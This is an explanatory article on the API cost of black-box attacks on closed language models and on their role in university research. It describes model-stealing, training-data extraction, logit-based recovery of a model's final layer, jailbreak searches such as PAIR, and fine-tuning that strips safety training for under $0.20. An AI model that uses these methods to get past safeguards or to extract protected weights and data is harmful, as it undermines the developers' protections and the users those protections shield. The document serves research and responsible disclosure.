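# The Cost of Black-Box Attacks on Closed AI Models and Its Place in University Research

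## What is a black-box attack, and what does a researcher pay for?

A black-box attack on an AI model is an attempt to make the model fail, or to extract information from it, using only its inputs and outputs. The attacker sends requests and studies the responses to find weak points. A white-box attack also uses the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) and the calculations it performs on each input. Criminals can mount black-box attacks, but the published ones come mainly from researchers who want to find and report flaws before someone exploits them.

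Outsiders study closed models this way because they rarely have an alternative. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent assessment of the leading AI companies, notes that third parties often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

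In a black-box attack, the researcher pays to query the model as a customer. The queries for several influential attacks cost between a few dollars and a few thousand dollars. People often cite these figures to argue for doing such work at universities, because it gives researchers access to the most advanced models without the budget of a frontier laboratory (a company that trains them). Whether this argument holds depends first on what the researcher is paying for.

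### How a query becomes a bill

Programs reach a closed model through an API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests to the provider's servers and receive answers. A researcher opens an account, enters payment details and writes a short script that submits text and saves the model's responses. A query is one request and its response. A script can send thousands of queries overnight, within the provider's rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can make in a given time.

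Providers meter text in tokens, units that are often part of a word. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for the Claude models, equates an average web page of 10 kilobytes with about 2,500 tokens, or roughly four characters per token. Input tokens (what the researcher sends) and output tokens (what the model writes) carry separate prices, and OpenAI describes the total charge as the sum of each category at its own rate. With prices per million tokens, the formula is:

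cost of a query = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

In autumn 2026 Anthropic charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. A query with a 1,000-token prompt, about a page and a half, and a 500-token answer cost 1.4 cents, of which 0.4 cents was for input and 1 cent for output. A thousand such queries cost $14, and a hundred thousand cost $1,400. At list prices from the same season, the cost of the same query varied widely between models.

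| Model | Developer | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 1 query | 1,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $10 / $50 | $0.035 | $35 | $3,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 / $40 | $0.028 | $28 | $2,800 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4 / $20 | $0.014 | $14 | $1,400 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $2 / $10 | $0.007 | $7 | $700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.00035 | $0.35 | $35 |

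Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on all of these models, so the length of the answer affects the price more than the length of the question. If Opus 5.5 reasons at length and produces 5,000 output tokens, the query costs 10.4 cents, and a hundred thousand such queries cost $10,400. A 50-token refusal costs half a cent, so an attack that mostly fails can cost less per query than one that mostly succeeds.

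Both companies, however, halve their prices for batches of requests that do not need an immediate answer. Anthropic also charges less for text that a researcher sends repeatedly. On Opus 5.5, rereading a stored prompt costs a twentieth of the normal input price. In Anthropic's worked example, 50,000 input tokens cost $0.20 at the full rate, but $0.048 if 40,000 of them come from storage.

Any such figure needs a date because prices change quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was lowering the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model at the time, by roughly 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20 per million tokens. By late September the company was selling a successor, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50. A hundred thousand queries of the size used here would have cost about $400 before the July cut, $80 after it and $35 on the successor. OpenAI did not cut the price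 of the more powerful GPT-5.6 Sol in that round. Models are also replaced quickly. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a later price page, already lists GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol.

### What the researcher gets back

A researcher pays for a response, and some responses reveal more than others. The fullest access includes the model's weights and therefore its gradients, which show how strongly, and in which direction, a small change to each part of an input would push the output. An attacker with gradients can calculate a promising change to the input, while a black-box attacker has to guess one, pay to send it and look at the result.

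Some APIs return log probabilities, or logprobs, along with the text. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token and then choosing one, and a logprob is the logarithm of such a probability. Logprobs can reveal changes that are hard to detect in the text. If a model opens its reply with a refusal 99% of the time, and rewording the request lowers this to 90%, someone who reads one reply to each version will most likely see two refusals and miss the change. The same two queries would show the refusal's logprob moving from about −0.01 to −0.11. To detect the change from text alone, a researcher would have to pay for on the order of a hundred repeats of each version.

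Many services return only text, or only a refusal when a safeguard blocks the exchange. The researcher then learns that the attempt failed, but not how close it came to succeeding. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that outside evaluators with this kind of access cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs by sampling responses, so their results depend heavily on the techniques they happen to try. It adds that rate limits may keep the sample too small for statistically significant results.

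Papers use these terms differently. *Expanding External Access* classes log probabilities as "grey-box" access, between black-box and white-box. The early papers on prediction services treated confidence scores, which are much the same as log probabilities, as an ordinary part of black-box output. Two papers can therefore both describe a black-box attack when one had much more information in each response, and comparing their query counts is unfair to the paper that had less. Some useful material has no listed price. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts things like training data, source code and "helpful-only" versions of a model in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access.

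### What attacks try to achieve

An attack's aim determines how many queries it needs and how easy it is to tell whether it worked. In language model research, the most familiar aim is a jailbreak, an input that makes the model give help its developer meant it to refuse. Somebody has to grade the replies to judge whether a jailbreak worked, because a model may sound compliant and still supply nothing useful.

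Other attacks target the training data, which may include private records or a person's photograph. Others try to copy the model, either by recovering its parameters (weights) or by training an imitation that gives the same answers. Researchers usually test a copy by measuring how often it agrees with the original. Causing an error is the simplest aim to check, because the researcher only has to see whether the model's label changed. For example, a researcher might alter an image of a stop sign so slightly that a person still sees a stop sign but the model labels it a yield sign.

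### Where query counting began

Researchers were measuring attacks in queries before today's language models existed. By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller firms such as BigML ran prediction services. A customer uploaded data, the service trained a model on it, and the customer could then send new inputs and receive predictions. Google and BigML also let customers charge others for access to a model, and Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries.

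Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how little a copy of such a model could cost. Their plainest case is logistic regression, which turns a list of *d* numbers, **x**, into a probability:

f(**x**) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + β))

The attacker does not know the *d* weights in **w** or the constant β, so there are *d* + 1 unknowns. The services returned the probability itself, and inverting the function turns each response into a linear equation in those unknowns, so *d* + 1 independent queries are enough to solve for them. Across the team's test models, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which cost less than ten cents at Google's price.

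Tramèr and colleagues attacked models on the live services of Amazon and BigML. The targets were models they had trained in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's. The attacks took between 650 and 4,013 queries to produce copies that matched the originals on every tested input, and the slowest took about 35 minutes. BigML charged $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the subscription, so 4,013 queries would cost about 40 cents to $20. Some attacks needed up to 100 times more queries when they used only the predicted labels and not the probabilities.

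The same paper also gives an early example of work that a query count leaves out. An existing black-box method for reconstructing faces from a recognition model needed about 20,600 queries per person, or some 800,000 for all 40 people in the training set. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed the faces from the copy. At Google's minimum price, this cut the bill for queries from about $400 to $21. However, the researchers also needed ten hours of computing to solve the equations.

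In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) tried to make a target model misclassify inputs when they could see only its predicted labels. They used those labels to train a substitute model, found inputs that fooled the substitute, and tried them on the target. Researchers now call this a transfer attack. Starting from 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, they needed 6,400 inputs labeled by the target, a digit recognizer hosted by MetaMind, which then misread 78.72% of the altered images. When they started from real test images instead, the rate rose to 84.24%. Against models at Amazon and Google, 800 queries were enough to reach error rates of 96.19% and 88.94%.

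Papernot and colleagues tried to keep the number of queries low because APIs charge money, accounts have quotas, and a defender may notice heavy traffic. One refinement cut the queries to Amazon's model from 6,400 to 2,000 and lowered the success rate by about one percentage point. The targets were again models in the researchers' own accounts, and they were small by present standards, so these results are stronger evidence about the method than about the security of any product people relied on.

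Later papers converted the number of queries into dollars. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) used a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, so a million-query attack would cost $2,400. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) gave "a few hundred dollars" in its abstract as the budget for copying a language model of that period. The dollar amounts were mostly estimates based on the prices of comparable Google services.

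Recent papers still measure attacks by the number of queries they need. *From Head to Tail* (2025), on reconstructing faces from recognition models, calls query cost "a crucial metric, second only to the attack's success rate", and reports an attack that needs 3,500 queries where an earlier one needed 120,000. At the paper's minimum price of a tenth of a cent per call, that reduces the bill from $120 to $3.50. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports an attack that needs only 10 to 20 queries against an image service run by the Chinese company Tencent. Even so, the paper compares its method with only one rival on commercial services, because of "the high cost of commercial API calls". A fair comparison runs several methods on many inputs, so it can be expensive even when a single attack is very cheap.

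The query count was a reasonable measure of cost for image classifiers, since every call cost about the same, but it works badly for current language models. At autumn 2026 prices, a query may cost a thirtieth of a cent on Haiku 5.5 or ten cents on Opus 5.5 with a long answer, about 300 times as much. To convert a language-model study's query count into money, a reader needs to know the model, the date and the token lengths.

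### The claim in three parts

The case for black-box attacks as university research combines three claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

At list prices, a study of a few thousand short queries is cheap, even on the most expensive models. If a study needs millions of queries, or long reasoning on every attempt, whether it is cheap depends on the attack.

The second is that universities can buy them, which a published price does not guarantee. Anthropic offers some models only to organizations that pass one of its verification programs, and OpenAI restricts a life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind Research, to approved internal research. OpenAI charges $5 per million input tokens for that model, but a group without approval cannot buy access.

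The third claim, that the results are worth having, is the hardest to assess. An attack may be cheap because the flaw was obvious, or because the target was an old model about to be retired. For an attack to be worth a research group's time, the developer, other scientists or the public should learn something new from it, preferably something that also applies to the next model.

The combination attracts groups that cannot train frontier models, because the developer has already paid for the training and the researcher rents the finished system by the token at the same list price as a business. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that the cost of extracting a logistic regression model does not depend on how much data it was trained on, so a target can be expensive to build and still cheap to copy. They solved their equations on a two-core laptop, and all five worked at universities. The MetaMind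 attack involved researchers from two universities, OpenAI and the US Army Research Laboratory.

Still, anyone can run these queries at a low price, including the developer's staff, who can also inspect the weights. If universities have an advantage, it must come from something other than price, such as independence from the company that sells the model or a willingness to publish results the company would prefer to keep private.

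## What have influential attacks cost?

Four papers from late 2023 and early 2024 report the cost of attacks on closed commercial language models. The attacks were all on OpenAI's models, mainly versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran ChatGPT at the time.

The first of these attacks was also the cheapest. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, undid most of the model's safety training for less than $0.20. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 passages of the text OpenAI had used to train the model. In March 2024, two groups independently published a way to learn a model's internal dimensions from its outputs. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, also copied one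 layer from each of two older models for under $20 in total. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the cost of studying GPT-3.5 Turbo this way at under $1,000.

These prices are now historical. *Deprecation notice*, a list on OpenAI's developer forum, lists 28 September 2026 as the shutoff date for three of the five models that Carlini and colleagues attacked, and OpenAI had scheduled the other two for shutdown in January 2024. By OpenAI's definition, a model that has been shut down no longer accepts requests through the standard API, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on it. In the table, "estimate" marks an amount that the authors calculated but did not spend.

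| Paper | Target | Aim | Queries | API bill | Result | Authors' institutions | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, October 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023 version) | Remove safety training | One training job on 10 examples | Under $0.20 | Model complied with nearly any harmful request | Princeton, Virginia Tech, Stanford, IBM Research | Model superseded; OpenAI saw the results before publication |
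| Nasr and colleagues, November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Extract training data | — | $200 | Over 10,000 exact passages | Google DeepMind, Washington, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley, ETH Zurich | Model superseded; OpenAI worked with the team on a mitigation |
| Carlini and colleagues, March 2024 | ada and babbage | Copy the final layer | Under 20 million (ada), under 40 million (babbage) | $4 and $12 | Both layers recovered, apart from an unknown transformation | Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, Washington, McGill, OpenAI | Shutdown date January 2024 |
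| Same paper | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Measure the hidden dimension | Under 40 million | $200 (whole layer: $2,000, estimate) | OpenAI confirmed the number | Same | Shutoff date 28 September 2026 |
| Same paper | GPT-3.5 Turbo, chat version of November 2023 | Measure the hidden dimension | Under 40 million | $800 (whole layer: $8,000, estimate) | OpenAI confirmed the number | Same | Shutoff date 28 September 2026 |
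| Finlayson and colleagues, March 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version) | Measure the hidden dimension and map the possible outputs | 82 to 545 million (estimate) | $410 to $2,724 (estimate) | Dimension of at most about 4,650; best guess 4,096 | University of Southern California | OpenAI restricted the interface in March 2024 |

### Why a model's outputs reveal its size

The attack by Carlini and colleagues is a good example of how an attack's cost follows from its mathematics, because three numbers largely determine how many queries it needs: the model's hidden dimension, its vocabulary size and how many scores the API returns at a time.

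A language model passes a prompt through many layers and ends up with a list of *h* numbers, its hidden state. The number *h* is the hidden dimension, or width, of the model. The final layer turns the hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has *l* tokens, this layer is a matrix **W** with *l* rows and *h* columns, the embedding projection matrix. For a prompt *p* with hidden state **g**(*p*), the scores are:

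**z** = **W** · **g**(*p*)

The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary size *l* is usually much larger than the hidden state size *h*. In Meta's open-weight LLaMA models, *h* ranges from 4,096 to 8,192 and *l* is 32,000, while GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

Multiplying **W** by a hidden state adds up the *h* columns of **W**, each weighted by one number from the hidden state. Every list of scores the model can produce is therefore a weighted sum of the same *h* columns, so the lists all lie in a space of at most *h* dimensions, even though each has *l* entries.

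A toy model with three tokens and a hidden dimension of two shows the effect. The first token's score is the first hidden number, the second token's score is the second hidden number, and the third token's score is their sum. The hidden states (2, 1) and (1, 3) give the score lists (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 4). A third hidden state, (4, 0), gives (4, 0, 4), which is 2.4 times the first list minus 0.8 times the second. Any further prompt also gives a weighted sum of the first two lists, so someone who sees only the scores can work out that the hidden dimension is two.

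For a real model, the attacker collects *n* score lists and sets them side by side as the columns of a matrix **Q**. Since each column is **W** times a hidden state, **Q** = **W** · **H**, where **H** has *h* rows and holds the *n* hidden states. The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none of them is a mixture of the others. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor, so:

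rank(**Q**) ≤ *h*

The two sides are equal if **W** and **H** both have rank *h*. Carlini and colleagues consider this very likely for varied prompts, because otherwise all the hidden states, or all the columns of **W**, would have to lie in a space of fewer than *h* dimensions by coincidence.

When the number of lists, *n*, is less than *h*, each new list is independent of the earlier ones, and the attacker learns only that the dimension is at least *n*. The rank stops rising at *h* lists, and the attacker needs a few more to see that it has stopped. On Pythia 1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the rank grew with each query up to about that number and then stayed level.

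Computers round numbers, so in practice no list is an exact mixture of the others. The team therefore calculated the singular values of **Q**, which measure how far the lists spread in each independent direction, and looked for the point where these values fall almost to zero. This gave the right dimension to within one on five of six open-weight models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768. The team inspected the model and found that it used only 757 directions at its default numerical precision.

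The same calculation yields the final layer, but only as **W** multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. No number of queries can remove this uncertainty completely, because different final layers can produce identical outputs when the earlier layers are adjusted to match. To check the copies of ada and babbage, the team had to align them with the true weights. The remaining error was below 0.0007 on average, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialized matrix in the team's tests on open models.

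### From the dimension to the bill

The team knew of no commercial API that returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 tokens with a logit bias setting, for example to keep a word out of the answers. By combining the two, the team could see the scores of tokens that would not normally appear in the top five. One of the five places had to go to a reference token for comparison, so each query revealed four new scores, or *K* − 1 for an API that returns *K* log probabilities.

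A full list therefore takes *l* / (*K* − 1) queries, and the attacker needs about *h* lists to copy the layer:

queries to copy the layer ≈ *h* × *l* / (*K* − 1)

Measuring the dimension takes fewer queries. Leaving tokens out of the lists does not lower the rank as long as slightly more than *h* tokens remain, so the vocabulary drops out of the formula:

queries to measure the dimension ≈ *h* × *h* / (*K* − 1)

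For babbage, *h* is 2,048 and the vocabulary is about 50,000 tokens. The formulas give roughly 1 million queries for the dimension and 26 million for the layer, which is consistent with the paper's figures of under 4 million and under 40 million. A model twice as wide would need twice as many queries for its layer and four times as many for its dimension. If the API returned two log probabilities instead of five, each query would reveal one new score, and both query counts would quadruple.

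The dollar cost of the attack depends on how many tokens it uses. The simplest version sends one token and receives one, so it uses two tokens to learn four scores. Carlini and colleagues reduced this to little more than one token for every four scores by reading scores at several points in a longer reply. Copying babbage's layer requires about 102 million scores, or 26 million tokens at the improved rate. OpenAI charged $0.50 per million tokens for a model of this size, so the attack should cost about $13, compared with $12 in the paper. The same calculation for ada, which was half as wide and cost $0.40 per million tokens, gives about $5, compared with $4 in the paper.

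GPT-3.5 Turbo was more expensive. OpenAI's system added about seven tokens to every query on the chat model, so getting four scores took nine tokens instead of two in the simplest version of the attack. Measuring the hidden dimension cost $200 on the Instruct version, which completes text instead of holding a conversation, and $800 on the chat version.

The paper's abstract estimates that copying the whole layer of "gpt-3.5-turbo" would cost under $2,000, but that figure is for the Instruct version. The estimate for the chat version is $8,000. The team copied neither layer, to protect the weights. By the paper's figures, the extractions the team did carry out on OpenAI's models cost about $1,020. Finding the dimensions of the two GPT-3.5 versions cost $1,000 of that, and the other extractions, which gave the paper its best-known price, cost less than $20.

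Rate limits also make time a constraint, so Carlini and colleagues track it separately. At ten queries per second, 40 million queries would take about 46 days.

The project took longer than that. In a blog post about *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team dates the idea to 2020. They saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realized that the attack would work on commercial APIs. They built a proof of concept in November, notified the affected companies in December and published in March 2024, after Google and OpenAI had changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

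The result covers a single layer, and the team knew of no obvious way to reach the next one. They also saw no immediate practical consequences for a developer whose layer leaks. But they showed that about $1,000 worth of ordinary queries could reveal precise information about a commercial model's weights, and two large companies changed their products as a result. The International Conference on Machine Learning chose the paper by Carlini and colleagues for an oral presentation in 2024.

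### The same discovery at one university

Finlayson and colleagues started from the same observation about the final layer, and the price of their attack can depend on how the API behaves. They assumed a hidden dimension of 4,096, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an API that returns five log probabilities. In the best case, a full list of scores takes 20,000 calls, and collecting enough lists to map all the model's possible outputs costs $410. That version of the method is numerically unstable. A stable version takes 25,000 calls per list, which raises the total cost to $512.

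OpenAI's service did not always return the same numbers for the same query. Finlayson and colleagues suspected that slightly different copies of the model were running on different hardware. Their method needs about 133,000 calls per list to handle four such copies, which raises the estimated cost to $2,724. The abstract's "under $1000" fits the two cheaper versions of the method, but the team used the most expensive version on GPT-3.5 Turbo. These estimates are for mapping the outputs in full, and measuring the dimension alone takes fewer calls.

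Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 lists in February 2024. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th, which suggested an unusual width for a language model, since developers usually choose powers of two. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because errors in the data can only make it look larger and about 500 corrupted lists would explain the difference. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they thought GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used a similar number for each token, though its total could be much higher if only part of the model was active at a time.

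OpenAI told Carlini and colleagues whether their answer was right, and in return they agreed not to publish the dimensions of the GPT-3.5 models. Their exact figure is therefore secret, and the public has only the other team's unconfirmed estimate for a different version of the model.

Finlayson and colleagues were also more interested in how customers could use the method. A model's set of possible outputs works as a signature, which changes when the developer retrains the final layer. If the scores change but the signature does not, the developer has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A customer could use this to detect an unannounced update, or to find out that a company is selling someone else's open-weight model under its own name. Most of the expense is in first mapping the outputs. After that, a new full list of scores takes about 800 calls, and anyone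 can reuse the published map until the final layer changes. For a university group, this monitoring may be a better use of money than a single measurement of a model's width.

### Training data for $200

Language models memorize some of their training text, and Nasr and colleagues studied how much of it an outsider could extract. They counted a passage as memorized only if the model reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens of it exactly.

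The team first tried a method that had worked on other models, but only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it generated with ChatGPT belonged to memorized passages of training data. It then found an input that made the model drop its conversational style and produce training data about 150 times as often. The team spent $200 to collect more than 10,000 different passages, or less than two cents each. The longest was over 4,000 characters. The team also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9% contained memorized details such as email addresses and phone numbers.

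A larger budget would have produced more memorized passages. The team estimated a lower bound of 1.5 million, using a statistical method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. It thought this bound was far too low and that the total was more likely in the hundreds of millions, based on how an open-weight model behaved over many more queries.

The $200 covers only querying the model. Because OpenAI does not publish its training data, the team had to check whether the passages appeared in existing text. It merged several public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte dataset and searched it for matches. A 200-gigabyte sample of that dataset would have identified slightly under 20% as much, so a group with the same $200 and a small text collection would have confirmed perhaps 2,000 passages. Even the full dataset revealed only 70 copies of existing text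 among 494 outputs, while the researchers found 150 by searching Google by hand.

The team discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. Other people had posted about the strange outputs in early August without recognizing them as training data. Identifying the text was harder and more valuable than producing it, which was apparently easy enough for several people to do independently.

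The attack did not work on any other commercial model the team tried, but a further test points to a more general problem. The researchers gave the chat model the beginnings of 1,000 passages it had already leaked. It completed 3.5% of them correctly, while the Instruct version, which had less conversational training, completed 75%. The chat training had apparently hidden the memorized text without removing it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later reported two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples, so the finding did not depend on the first flaw alone.

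### Safety training undone for 20 cents

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. OpenAI sells it as a service. The customer uploads sample conversations, OpenAI trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer queries that version without seeing its weights. An attack through this service is not strictly black-box, because it changes the weights, but it still requires only an account and a means of payment.

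Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples, and the job cost less than $0.20. The resulting model complied with nearly any harmful instruction, including ones unlike the examples. The job cost so little because the provider charged by the amount of training text, and ten short conversations contain very little. The price did not depend on what the developer had spent making the model safe, which takes thousands or even millions of examples.

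Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models on ordinary public datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which teach a model to follow everyday instructions, weakened their safety training, though less severely. A company could therefore make its own chatbot less safe by accident. Anyone who offers a fine-tuned model to the public has reason to test it again, even if the original model passed every test.

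Qi and colleagues measured the loss of safety by writing 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, drawn from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and having GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. Such tests can cost more than the attack. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), which studies ways to prevent this loss of safety, puts a single evaluation of one model at more than $5, over 25 times what Qi and colleagues paid for the training job.

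### Counting queries in jailbreaks

Jailbreak researchers often report how many queries it takes to get a model to comply with one harmful request. PAIR, a method that a group at the University of Pennsylvania published in 2023, typically needs about 20. Other early methods, which use the model's scores to guide their search, need thousands.

At one cent per query, 20 queries cost 20 cents and 5,000 cost $50. For a test set of 100 requests, the totals would be $20 and $5,000.

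The gap comes from how much each query contributes. A score-based search makes a small change to the input and keeps it if the log probability of a compliant answer goes up. In PAIR, a second language model reads the target's whole reply and rewrites the attempt, so a single query can lead to an entirely different approach. PAIR also works on services that return only text.

The comparison somewhat overstates PAIR's advantage. The 20 queries to the target don't include the tokens used by PAIR's second model. A score-based search may also need only the first token of each reply, so each query can cost much less. A better measure would be the total spent per successful jailbreak on the same model and requests.

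### Who did the work

The two papers with the most striking results about closed models were collaborations between university and industry researchers. The training-data paper had ten authors. Seven held positions at Google DeepMind, including three who also held university positions, and the remaining three were at Cornell, UC Berkeley and ETH Zurich. The projection-matrix paper had fourteen authors, with nine at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI and four at universities.

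According to the training-data paper's list of contributions, Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, both at Google DeepMind, ran the queries to ChatGPT. Nasr also built the system that generated terabytes of text from 17 other models for comparison, and Carlini assembled the nine-terabyte dataset and the software to search it. A university group could have paid the $200, but would have found the project much harder without a company's engineers and computers.

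Permission was the main constraint on the projection-matrix paper. Carlini and colleagues say they chose their five targets because these were the only commercial models for which they could get advance approval. OpenAI then confirmed the dimensions, and paying for more queries could not have provided that confirmation. A less well-known group might not have received the same cooperation, though the paper offers no evidence either way.

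The researchers also don't divide neatly into university and industry. The 2023 paper lists Eric Wallace under UC Berkeley and A. Feder Cooper under Cornell, while the 2024 paper lists them under OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, who led the 2016 work on copying models from prediction services, co-wrote both papers. Some of what these teams knew about attacks came from universities, even when a company employed most of the authors.

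The fine-tuning paper is closer to cheap university research. Six of its seven authors were at Princeton, Virginia Tech or Stanford, and the seventh was at IBM Research, which did not make the model under attack. Three researchers in the computer science department of the University of Southern California wrote the paper on model dimensions. They found the same weakness in the same month as the much larger team around Google DeepMind, and the most expensive version of their method would have cost about $2,700 in queries.

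## What does the API bill leave out?

The $2,700 estimate for the attack by Finlayson and colleagues leaves out the time the three researchers spent working out the mathematics, writing the software and checking the results. The full cost of an attack study also includes salaries, the group's own computers, work on ideas that fail and the time it takes to report a flaw to the developer. Even the API bill may be incomplete, because a paper may give the price of its final run but not of the queries that led up to it.

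### Paying for more than the target

Besides the target model, researchers running automated jailbreak studies often pay for an attacker model, as in PAIR, and a grader model that checks whether each answer is harmful.

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) gives an unusually complete count of the queries an attack uses. Richard Young, at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, repeated a known jailbreak method on ten models, with 100 harmful requests for each. The method runs several conversations with the target in parallel and drops the ones that make little progress. Young ran the study through a cloud service over 14 days in December 2025 and estimated its total cost at $2,400. Of the 97,501 queries, 31,208 went to the targets, 31,208 to the grader and 35,085 to the attacker model, so counting only queries to the targets would have captured about a third of the total.

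Grading the answers can cost more than the attack itself. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) describes an automated search for jailbreaks in which three models from different companies grade every answer. Grading made up 54% to 72% of the API spending.

Someone also has to check the graders. Gautam and colleagues at Microsoft compared theirs with 1,100 examples that people had labeled for earlier studies. With the first set of grading instructions, the human labels matched only 66.5% of the graders' "harmful" verdicts, because the graders counted answers as harmful if they discussed a dangerous topic without giving real help. New instructions raised the figure to 91.3%. The team paid nothing for these labels, but a study of a new kind of harm would have to produce its own. Young had a second model grade 500 conversations, and it disagreed with the first grader on about a fifth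 of them. He recommended that future studies add human evaluation.

Computing can also cost far more than the API bill when a group runs some of the models itself. *AgenticRed* (2026), another automated search for attacks, reports that one five-day run cost $500 to $1,000. Nearly all of that was for three graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run AI models). Queries to GPT-5 cost about $10, or 1–2% of the total.

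Transfer attacks can have the same problem, because the researcher develops them on a local model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that GCG, a well-known white-box method, tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps to produce one short attack string. None of these 256,000 tests appears on a provider's bill if the model runs on the group's own hardware.

Disclosure takes time more than money. Gautam and colleagues shared their findings on the newest models with the affected companies before publishing, and the team that extracted ChatGPT's training data waited 90 days after reporting to OpenAI. During such a wait, researchers may have to answer questions, repeat tests and check whether a fix works. None of these studies reports what that labor cost.

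### One attack, several prices

"The attack cost $100" can mean the cost of one successful attack, the final run, the whole project, or repeating the attack once someone has published it.

The price per success is usually the lowest cost figure. Gautam and colleagues' search found 579 jailbreaks for $41.07, or about 7 cents each, against four models with moderate safeguards. Another run, against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, which resisted more strongly, found 258 for $74.78, or 29 cents each. When the team sent the selected prompts again, only about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini.

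The paper gives the price of the method as $115.85, the combined cost of the two runs. This does not include the 90 search cycles the team ran to compare three versions of its agent. At the cheaper run's average of $1.14 per cycle, those would have added roughly $100 and nearly doubled the bill. The reported time of 15.4 hours also apparently leaves out the time the agent spent reading results and rewriting its program between cycles, since the two runs' 186 five-minute cycles alone come to 15.5 hours.

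The project price covers all of this and the people who do the work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent months developing the attack it published in 2026.

Repeating a known attack avoids most of the work of inventing it. Young adapted the original attack's public code to new models and obtained 839 successes for $2,400, or $2.86 each. His query bill was 12 times that of the Nasr team's original attack on ChatGPT, but the work needed one author and two weeks of running time. This makes replication a good student project, and it can show whether newer models still have an old weakness.

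The cost of repeating a published attack is the relevant figure for judging how dangerous it is, since a criminal who copies the method does not pay for the research. A university planning a new study needs to know the cost of the whole project, including the research.

### A worked budget

Suppose one researcher spends half a year developing a new attack. Salary figures for penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission, give a rough idea of what that time costs. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) uses an average US salary of $125,034 a year, from the job site Indeed. The other amounts in this budget are assumptions.

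| Item | Cost | Share of total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year of one researcher | $62,517 | 95.7% | Average salary of a US penetration tester |
| Development queries | $1,500 | 2.3% | Assumption |
| Grading | $1,000 | 1.5% | Assumption |
| Final run | $300 | 0.5% | Assumption |
| Total | $65,317 | 100% | |

The final run is the number most likely to appear in the abstract, and it is about one two-hundredth of the total.

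Penetration testers mostly attack networks, and their pay is an imperfect guide to academic salaries. With an assumed salary of $90,000, the researcher would cost $45,000 and the whole project $47,800, and the final run would be about 0.6% of that total. The table also omits benefits, overhead, a supervisor's time and local computing. Five searches at the upper *AgenticRed* estimate would add $5,000. None of these changes makes the final run a large part of the cost. For the $300 run to be a tenth of the total, labor would have to cost $200, or a little over three hours at the penetration tester's rate.

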